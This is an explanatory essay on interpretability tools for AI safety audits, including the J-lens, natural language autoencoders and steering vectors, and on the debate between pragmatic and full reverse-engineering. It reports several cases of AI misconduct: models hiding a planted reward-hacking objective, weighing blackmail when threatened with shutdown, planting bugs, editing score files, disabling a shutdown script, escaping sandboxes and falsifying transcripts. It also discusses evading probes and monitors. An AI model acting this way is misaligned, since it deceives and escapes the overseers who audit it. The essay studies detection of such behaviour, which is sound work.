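| Computational | What problem does it solve? | Adding two numbers | Predicting the next token, which here is a sum |
| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | Add the digits in binary and carry | Estimate the total on one path and find the last digit on another |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Transistors in logic gates | Weights and activations |

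Olah's advantages give researchers complete access to the implementation, and the circuits he hopes to read from the weights are at the algorithmic level. Lillicrap and Kording, by contrast, think researchers can understand a network's objective, which belongs to the computational level, and how the network learns, which is not one of Marr's levels. Their doubts concern the algorithmic level, and only for whole networks that do complicated things. They could accept every circuit in Anthropic's papers and still think nobody will ever combine such circuits into an account of Claude.

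The microprocessor example shows that complete knowledge of an implementation doesn't automatically reveal the algorithm, and that respectable methods can produce convincing but misleading results. It can't show that a language model has no algorithm simple enough to find, because the chip did have one. Claude has one for addition, but nobody knows how much of the rest of the model is like addition and how much is like Go, which has no known simple algorithm for playing well.

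## What partial understanding already does for safety

Safety auditors usually ask about something narrower than how a whole model works, such as why it gave one strange answer or whether it behaved well only because it recognised a test. Several tools now help answer such questions by reading part of a model's activations, though a text search or a simple steering vector sometimes works just as well.

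### A planted objective

In 2025, a group led by Samuel Marks trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of investigators to find it. Some teams could examine the model's internals, while others could only talk to it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the group planted the objective in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained the model on text that included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, from a liking for chocolate in recipes to a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. An investigator who noticed the model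 adding chocolate to recipes had therefore found only a symptom of the underlying cause, which was that the model had learned about errors in its scoring and exploited them.

In earlier work on this model, AI agents could solve the puzzle with an SAE trained on the invented documents from the model's training data, but not with one trained on other text. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as an elaborate way to search the training data for incriminating passages.

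Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise with a newer agent and an SAE trained on general text. The SAE did not reliably help. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. Ordinary text search did much better. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Agents with all the training data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages. Search worked here because the training data included a written description of the objective. It would be much less useful if a model had picked up an objective from rewards alone.

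### What the Jacobian lens computes

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, immediately or later. It needs only a small amount of ordinary text.

For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a tiny change in the residual stream would change the final layer's residual stream, at the same token and at later ones. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian. They averaged it over many positions in a thousand short texts to get one matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they compute

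lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and U is its unembedding matrix. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a small step along some direction raises the score for "spider" at a rate of 2 in one text, 4 in another and 0 in a third. The average rate is 2, so the direction generally pushes the model toward saying "spider", though it has no effect in the third text. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies U directly to h. It works fairly well in late layers but often produces noise in earlier ones.

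On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model used the concept before computing the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction contained some of the direction for "8".

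In a stricter test, Gurnee and colleagues found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. They split each direction into a part that 25 lens words could express and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for 10–15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the lens part in later layers.

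Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this small set of representations to a "global workspace", a proposed system in the brain that makes selected information available to many processes at once. It also likens the set to the brain activity that people can describe and control. An auditor can use the lens without accepting either comparison.

### What the lens misses

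Some of a model's computation bypasses these representations. Given a Spanish passage and asked for a famous author in the same language, Sonnet 4.5 normally named Gabriel García Márquez. After "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in its representations, it named Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A harmful habit that a model had practised often enough might also bypass these representations, and the lens would then miss it.

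The lens can also name only concepts that correspond to a single token. So "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words, and other concepts may not appear recognisably.

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the work publicly. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he calls the central evidence compelling but expects the lens to miss important concepts and raise many false alarms. His team reproduced several results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the poetry and arithmetic tests failed. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris had related directions.

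A refinement called the J++ lens is meant to reduce noise in the average. Suppose that, out of ten equally large groups of token positions, nine give a rate of 2 for "spider" and one gives 50. The average is 6.8, but it falls to 2 if the last group is left out. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each cluster, and combine the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. They also filter out spurious words and adopt an improvement from another variant, the R-lens, that changes how the calculation passes backwards through the network. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their tests, the J++ lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than either earlier version, though they describe the work as preliminary.

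In the model with the planted objective, the original J-lens found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words as the model began its answers, even to unrelated questions such as what 17 times 23 is. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective, and the logit lens found neither in the model that had it. An investigator would still have had to notice them among more ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat". Nanda was very impressed by the result, but warns that training a model for such experiments may make it constantly represent the narrow subject of that training, so a real hidden objective could be harder to see.

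Another experiment used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared as it began to answer ordinary coding requests. But many of these words already appeared after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect those documents rather than an intention to cheat.

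### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one test, an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues ran this test 180 times on Sonnet 4.5, and the model never attempted blackmail. But in 71% of the runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test.

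The J-lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. After the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words and word fragments, the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or 7%. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test accounts for only part of its good behaviour.

Nanda points out a confound. Removing these directions makes the model less likely to write the words in its reasoning, and what it writes there affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, since the model never attempted blackmail in the original runs where it didn't mention a test. Researchers could test for this confound by blocking the same words from the output without changing the activations. Removing the directions for 28 unrelated words would help rule out general damage.

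Auditors can also suppress test awareness with a much simpler tool. For an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from two prompts, one stating that the model was being tested and the other a matched control. Subtracting this vector made the model mention the test less on three evaluations where it often showed awareness. The auditors didn't need a dictionary because they already knew which concept they wanted to target.

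SAE features can affect test awareness too, though their labels may not show it. One SAE feature was most active on passages about subjects such as the Hubble constant, so a researcher might have labelled it "technical writing". But the J-lens linked it to "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature turned out to respond to hoax science papers. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed it, the model mentioned a test in 10 of 50 runs of the blackmail scenario, down from 28.

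### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works somewhat like an SAE, but it represents an activation as a short text description instead of a list of active features. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives the activation in place of a token's embedding and generates the description. The reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

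Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small squared error and adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the same error. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested accounted for 60–80% of the variance in activations.

A description can produce a low reconstruction error without being true or even readable. For example, the two copies could develop a private code. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

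A more serious problem is that the verbalizer may make things up. Before the main training, it learns from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guesses what a language model would be thinking about as it reads a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it could also teach the verbalizer to write plausible stories about a model's thoughts. The verbalizer might also add its own inferences that the activation doesn't contain.

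The finished NLAs do invent details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, they could check only claims about the text the model was reading, not claims about the model's suspicions, which can't be checked against a transcript.

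Editing a description and measuring the effect on the model gives better evidence. In one experiment, the system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and steered with the difference. The model then gave more odd numbers than it did when steered with a random vector. The edit contained no instruction to choose odd numbers, so the result supports the NLA's explanation of why the model chose even ones. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

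NLAs also revealed signs of test awareness that models had not put into words. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any token's description referred to an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts counted on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The 5% cut-off matters because a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% per description would make about 5% of transcripts count by chance. The method flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

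The method can also miss awareness of being tested. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than Opus 4.6 openly expressed, apparently because few of the 50 tokens fell near the relevant remarks. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test would take fewer resources, but the question might lead it to conclude that it had been, even if it had not considered this before. A deceptive model could also lie.

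In the hidden-objective exercise, agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data. Typically, they got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases. The NLA's training text didn't include the invented study, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the model trained on that study. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual biases but not the idea behind them. An NLA also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but it did not help those that could search only the first-stage data.

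### Investigating odd behaviour in new models

Anthropic has used these tools to investigate strange behaviour in models before release. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model assumed the user spoke Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that some training examples paired a translated question with an answer in the original language, and later found such examples. A program that compared the languages of questions and answers could probably have found them too, but someone would have had to think of running it.

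In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-execution tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. References to deception appeared only at the final answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. In a similar case, the J-lens showed the word "hiding" before the tool returned a result, probably because the system prompt described tool calls as private, and an auditor who hadn't seen the prompt might have suspected deception.

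The J-lens produced these readouts in other incidents from the Opus 4.6 audit:

| What the model did | Words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Planted a bug after failing to find one | panic, fake |
| Edited a score file instead of improving the system | manipulation, realistic |
| Treated another agent's approval as a human's | fake, fraud, unsafe |

An auditor could discover all three actions by reading the transcripts and checking the files. The readouts mainly offer clues about how the model represented its actions. For the planted bug, "fake" appeared in the readouts before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

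The lens was more useful when the explanation was not obvious. During an earlier audit, Opus 4.5 ignored fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The lens's readout included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model took the results for an attack. Nanda says he would not have thought of this explanation himself, and he considers the lens better at suggesting explanations than at confirming them.

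Gurnee and colleagues also gave the tools to an automated investigator and compared its findings on six cases. With the J-lens, it did slightly better than with SAEs and about as well as with NLAs on four cases. On the language-switching case, it scored 6.0 with the lens and 9.9 with an NLA, partly because the lens showed no Russian words at the early positions. But the correct answers in this comparison came from earlier NLA results, which gave NLAs an advantage.

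The J-lens needs one matrix multiplication per reading, while an NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token in a 100,000-token agent transcript would therefore take about 50 million tokens for a single layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, so investigators have to choose which passages to examine in longer ones.

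## Whether safety needs full reverse-engineering

Auditors already get useful answers from tools that read only part of a model, but researchers disagree about whether such tools will be enough for models that could do serious harm and hide their intent. On the field's original purpose, testingthewaters quotes Elhage and colleagues, who hoped in 2021 that reverse-engineering might reveal the safety problems of powerful models before anyone built those models. Since then, two of the teams that did the most to pursue this goal have shifted to work that produces results sooner.

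### What behaviour can't reveal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for looking inside models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Part of it is an argument about deception, which amounts to this:

1. A deceptive model would behave well whenever it thought its developers were watching.
2. Tests show only how a model behaves while its developers are watching.
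3. Good test results therefore can't distinguish a deceptive model from an honest one.
4. The two models differ in what they compute internally, so developers need to look there.

Amodei compares relying on behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists. The answers may be worth something, but they are obviously unreliable.

Developers could avoid the problem with tests so realistic that the model can't recognise them as tests, but such tests are getting harder to make. Google DeepMind's interpretability team points out that a model can recognise text written by a language model, which rules out most of the easy ways to make tests.

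Anthropic ran into this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that the model never took the harmful action in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but said it suspected a test in over 80% of them. When researchers steered it away from some of the directions that seemed to represent this suspicion, the rate of harmful actions rose to 8 or 9%. Random directions had no such effect. Even with steering, the model did no worse than its predecessor, and Anthropic thought that recognising a test had mostly reminded it of its principles. So the model may not have been scheming, but its score of zero was still misleading.

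This is good evidence for looking inside a model, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to understand the model completely. According to the DeepMind team, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts worked best, and the researchers who used it had a very incomplete understanding of the model.

Developers can also read the reasoning that models write before they act. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their confined environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had researched how to edit or delete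 their transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages.

Henry argues that investigators need evidence that doesn't depend on what the agents wrote. Nobody appears to have examined the model's activations, though, so the incident can't show whether doing so would have helped.

The fourth step of the argument also assumes that a model can't disguise its activations. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a probe detected none of what it was supposed to detect. The experimenters needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a deployed model would not normally have. In principle, a network could even hide deception in its weights so well that finding it would be like breaking a code. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* replies that ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network,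 because the algorithms that networks learn are a special group that is much less like a code.

### Searching a complete list of features

Amodei hopes for something like a brain scan that would have a high probability of finding a model's problems, from a tendency to seek power to flaws that let users get around its safeguards. One way to get it would be to list and correctly label all of a model's features. If every dangerous plan has to use some of these features, auditors could search the list for suspicious ones, including some that nobody had thought to test for.

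Researchers are a long way from having such a list. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, while the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 12 million working features.

A complete list of features would not be enough, because even an honest model would have features for lying. To distinguish it from a deceptive model, auditors would need to know when those features are active and what the rest of the network does with them. Supporters of full reverse-engineering can accept this objection, because it is a reason to map the circuits as well as the features, but mapping both would take much more work.

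### The 2027 target

Amodei also announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. His personal forecast was more cautious, and he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035). He worried that this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

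As of early December 2026, Anthropic's tools still miss some concepts and produce some made-up details, and published audits don't show that the tools are close to the target. Success would also be hard to demonstrate, because without a full list of a model's problems, nobody can calculate what share the tools found. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, Anthropic still has some time, and AI agents may speed up the research.

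However, the target never required full reverse-engineering. A tool could detect most problems without explaining most of the model, as a smoke alarm can detect most fires without anyone knowing how they started.

### Doubts about explaining complex systems

A month after Amodei's essay, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that years of work in the field had failed to provide insight into AI behaviour. They blamed the field's underlying assumption that researchers can explain a complex system by reducing it to small mechanisms. If neural networks are complex systems and such systems resist this kind of reduction, more work of the same sort will keep failing.

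Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the record too harshly. Anthropic's experiments on Dallas and on addition explained real behaviour and correctly predicted the effects of several changes. But Hendrycks and Hiscott could accept all these results and still doubt that thousands more like them would add up to an account of a whole model.

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* has a better reply: biologists have learned a great deal about complex systems by studying them at several levels of abstraction, with far less access to their subjects than interpretability researchers have. This supports studying complex systems, but not necessarily a complete account built from the smallest parts, which biologists don't have for any animal.

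*The limited upside of interpretability* argues that an agent and its environment may be "computationally irreducible", meaning that nobody can predict exactly what the agent will do any faster than by running it in that environment. Knowing the agent's internals would then provide no shortcut. This doesn't rule out coarser predictions, which are often all a developer needs.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie reviewed the proposed ways interpretability might make AI safer and rejected nearly all of them. He doubted that it would help audit models for deception or predict what future systems will be like. He complained that researchers mostly used it to explain things after the fact, and thought they should work on each safety goal directly.

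Some of this is now out of date. Auditors have since used a model's internals to investigate possible deception, though simpler methods sometimes worked just as well. Researchers at OpenAI also predicted a weight-sparse model's mistake before they saw it, but such predictions are still rare.

Segerie also warned that successful interpretability could help developers build more capable AI. Goodfire's plans give this worry some support, because the company expects interpretability to improve model training and make AI development more efficient. Whether this would be harmful depends on whether control improves faster than capability, which nobody has measured.

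### What an incomplete account can rule out

Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to hope for full reverse-engineering. When the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what models are thinking before competition pushes companies to deploy systems as capable as people. Wiblin suggested that one reason no tool could make anyone really confident is that even if researchers understood 90% of a model, deception could be in the other 10%, or in the last 1%.

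This is logically sound, but a result can make something much less likely without ruling it out. Suppose auditors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful objective. If their tools would find such an objective 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1.1%.

Understanding 90% of a model doesn't give auditors a 90% chance of finding a hidden objective. The objective may depend on rare features, which dictionaries cover badly, or on a mechanism the model has learned to conceal. If there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and the auditors' tools would find it 30% of the time, finding nothing only lowers that chance to 7.2%. The percentage of a model that researchers have explained is therefore a poor measure of safety unless they also know how reliably their tools find the features and mechanisms that matter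 for safety.

Supporters of full reverse-engineering see the unexplained part as a reason to keep going until they have explained everything. Nanda, by contrast, doesn't think any branch of safety research can provide certainty, so he wants developers to combine several imperfect safeguards. He thinks a tool that finds deception with medium reliability would be very valuable as one of them, provided it has "some signal and is de-correlated" from the others (quoted in Henry).

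How much a second detection method helps depends on how often it fails in the same cases as the first. If a monitor of written reasoning misses 20% of deceptive acts, a probe misses 40%, and their failures are independent, only 8% of deceptive acts escape both. If the probe fails whenever the monitor does, 20% still escape and the probe adds nothing. Failures could coincide if a model learned to evade both methods, or if both worked badly on an unfamiliar kind of deception.

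### Google DeepMind's turn to pragmatic interpretability

On 1 December 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues announced that over the past year they had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. A researcher first picks a goal that would help advanced AI go well, then a "proxy task", a test on current models that tracks progress towards that goal. For example, a researcher who wants to find hidden goals in future systems might practise finding one planted in a current model. The researcher tries the simplest methods first and complicated ones only if those fail. The methods don't have to involve the model's internals.

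One of the DeepMind team's reasons was that models had begun to do things worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and cheating on tasks. The team was also disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and said that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. It also listed obstacles such as self-repair and the persistent reconstruction error of SAEs.

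The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, trying to rebuild activations more accurately with fewer features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year. Accuracy scores improved, but nobody knew what score an SAE would need to be useful. Trying SAEs on practical tasks was more informative, even though the results were often poor.

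In another investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before finishing. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the user had asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's reasoning and found that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the investigation without using more elaborate tools to study the model's internals.

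The team still regards reverse-engineering as one bet among several, but wants researchers to judge it by its results on tasks too. In reply to the objection that they were just giving up, the team accepted that, strictly speaking, they were suggesting the field give up on complete reverse-engineering. They did not think safety required a complete account.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). According to the update, the team's main focus had been a long-term programme to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study models' thinking at different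 levels of abstraction, which is partly what critics of reduction would recommend.

The team now focuses on detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and on finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

One reason for the change is that developers may soon learn less from reading what models write. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey also cites the need to investigate incidents. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking".

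The decline of written reasoning weakens part of DeepMind's case. In 2025, its researchers were pleasantly surprised by how much they could learn just by reading a model's reasoning, as they did with Gemini. However, Nanda had already told Wiblin that this evidence was "very fragile". If it becomes less reliable, reading the reasoning, which is the simplest method, will fail more often and researchers will have to look inside models more. They may still need only a good detector for a few kinds of hidden reasoning, which Anthropic is now trying to build.

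### The case for carrying on

Leo Gao, a co-author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse transformers, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published four days after DeepMind's announcement. He was speaking for himself, not his team. He expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to look very different from current models. His main argument is that a fix that works for unknown reasons might then stop working without warning, while someone who understands why a fix works can better judge whether it will carry over.

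The Sonnet 4.5 experiment illustrates the problem. Suppose auditors try the same steering method on a much more advanced model, and the model still takes no harmful actions. It may be well behaved, or it may recognise tests in a way that the steering vector doesn't affect. Auditors who knew how the model identifies a test could check whether they had switched that mechanism off.

Gao compares this to the difference between debugging a program by printing a few values and using a proper debugger, which can show programmers at once that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also argues that ambitious work has clear measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with values predicted from their explanations and measure how much worse the model performs. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests he can think of, so researchers have to start with weaker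 tests and gradually make them stricter.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares a well-known circuit from 2022 with the circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse models. The 2022 circuit included more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The circuits in the weight-sparse models explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because OpenAI trained new models to be easy to interpret. He hopes that researchers can fully explain a model like GPT-1 and use what they learn to explain GPT-2.

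One reader replied that full understanding is probably impossible whichever way Gao defines it. If it means being able to answer any question about a model, it requires more detail than a person can hold. If it means answering one question at a time, the person still has to show that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. If good but fallible arguments are enough, the reader couldn't see how the goal differs from pragmatic interpretability. Gao could answer that it differs in how much of the model an argument has to cover, but that is a difference of degree.

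Another reader gave a reason to prefer deeper methods even if they remain imperfect. Suppose developers train a model until a lie detector stops reacting. The model may have stopped lying, or it may have learned to lie in ways the detector misses. If the developers understood what caused the lying, they could correct that and would have less need to train against the detector.

DeepMind's researchers expect that if AGI arrives soon, the first dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models, so methods that work now have a reasonable chance of working on those systems. They also doubt that anyone can tell which basic research will still apply to a very different kind of AI. Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies trying.

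### Whether short-term tasks crowd out understanding

Critics of pragmatic interpretability worry that researchers could eventually treat better scores as the only kind of progress. Suppose one team discovers how a model represents honesty, but its lie detector is no better than asking another model to read the transcript. A second team catches 5% more lies without knowing why its method works. If researchers keep only what beats the simplest method, they will keep the second project and drop the first. Work on a model's internals is also at a disadvantage because it tends to be slower and more expensive.

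Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language autoencoders help agents uncover a planted objective. But the autoencoders don't show which part of an activation produced a description, so an auditor can get a valuable clue without learning how the model works.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, told Segerie in 2023 that nobody can judge novel research this way, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. In a comment on DeepMind's announcement, he similarly argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The comparison leaves out all the curious people whose open-ended research led nowhere, which weakens it.

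The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For instance, a researcher who thinks they know why a model deceives users can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the deception. The team recommends exploring freely for about two weeks and then looking for such a test. It concedes that strict time limits may prevent some breakthroughs, but thinks the field already does too much curiosity-driven research.

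The announcement itself contains some evidence for looser limits. A project supervised by Lindsey began with only the vague question "What is the Assistant?" The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its assistant character. They could then test a practical question, whether holding that direction at a high value would make the model harder to manipulate. DeepMind's researchers accept that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with a task. They attribute the success of Lindsey's group partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where there is more left to discover.

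In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Chris Potts considers the more general view that engineers need results rather than understanding. He treats it as a reasonable "wait and see" position, but says that if he held it, he would hope somebody else was taking the opposite one. Waiting works only if enough other people pursue that understanding. Anthropic and DeepMind are both prioritizing more immediate work, so smaller groups such as Goodfire and ARC may end up doing a larger share of the ambitious research.

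### Goodfire's optimism

Goodfire thinks researchers can learn to understand, debug and deliberately design frontier models. It says the field is young, with fewer than 150 full-time researchers by its own guess. It also expects automated methods to improve as AI does, and sees signs that models organise information in a regular way. For example, researchers can work out a species' place on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes.

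These are good reasons to fund the research, but they don't show that a complete account is possible. A model can represent species in an orderly way and still depend on thousands of untidy rules elsewhere. Goodfire acknowledges that success is not guaranteed and that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour people can explain.

Goodfire also has a commercial reason to be optimistic. In November 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had talked with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to want outsiders to repeat Goodfire's results, which they can do for open models, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since Amodei wrote that the company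 would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability. DeepMind's researchers deny that they changed course to prove themselves useful to Google.

### Facts, timelines and standards of assurance

The dispute is partly about how orderly networks are. DeepMind's researchers suspect that a network has some clear structure, which explains the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also help it perform well. On this view, interpretability has succeeded by studying the clear part and has made little progress on the rest. Goodfire expects much more of a network to be orderly. Researchers could narrow the disagreement by replacing more and more of a model with their explanations. It would favour Goodfire's view if the model continued to perform well, and DeepMind's if performance always collapsed once they reached the rarer behaviours.

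Two people who agree about the facts could judge the same project differently and both be right, because they have different timelines in mind. DeepMind's researchers want their work to pay off within about ten years and give particular weight to the possibility that AGI is two to five years away. The reader who defended deeper methods calls a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. AI progress shortens the time available but also makes each year of research more productive.

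Nanda has described his change of mind as a move from work with a low chance of mattering enormously to work with a high chance of mattering a fair amount. Suppose full reverse-engineering has a 5% chance of arriving in time and would remove all of a certain risk, while pragmatic work has a 60% chance of removing a fifth of it. The expected reductions are 5% and 12%, so pragmatic work looks better. If the chance of full reverse-engineering were 15%, it would look better instead. Nobody can estimate these probabilities accurately enough to know which approach is better, which is a good reason for the field to do some of each.

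The remaining disagreement is about how much assurance people need. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who answered Ngo's comment, thinks that measures such as monitoring written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe, but he accepts that developers might not know in advance that they had succeeded. Ngo prefers research that would give them that knowledge if it works. A developer could reasonably accept a 1.1% chance of a hidden harmful objective in a model that recommends films and reject it in one that controls a power grid.
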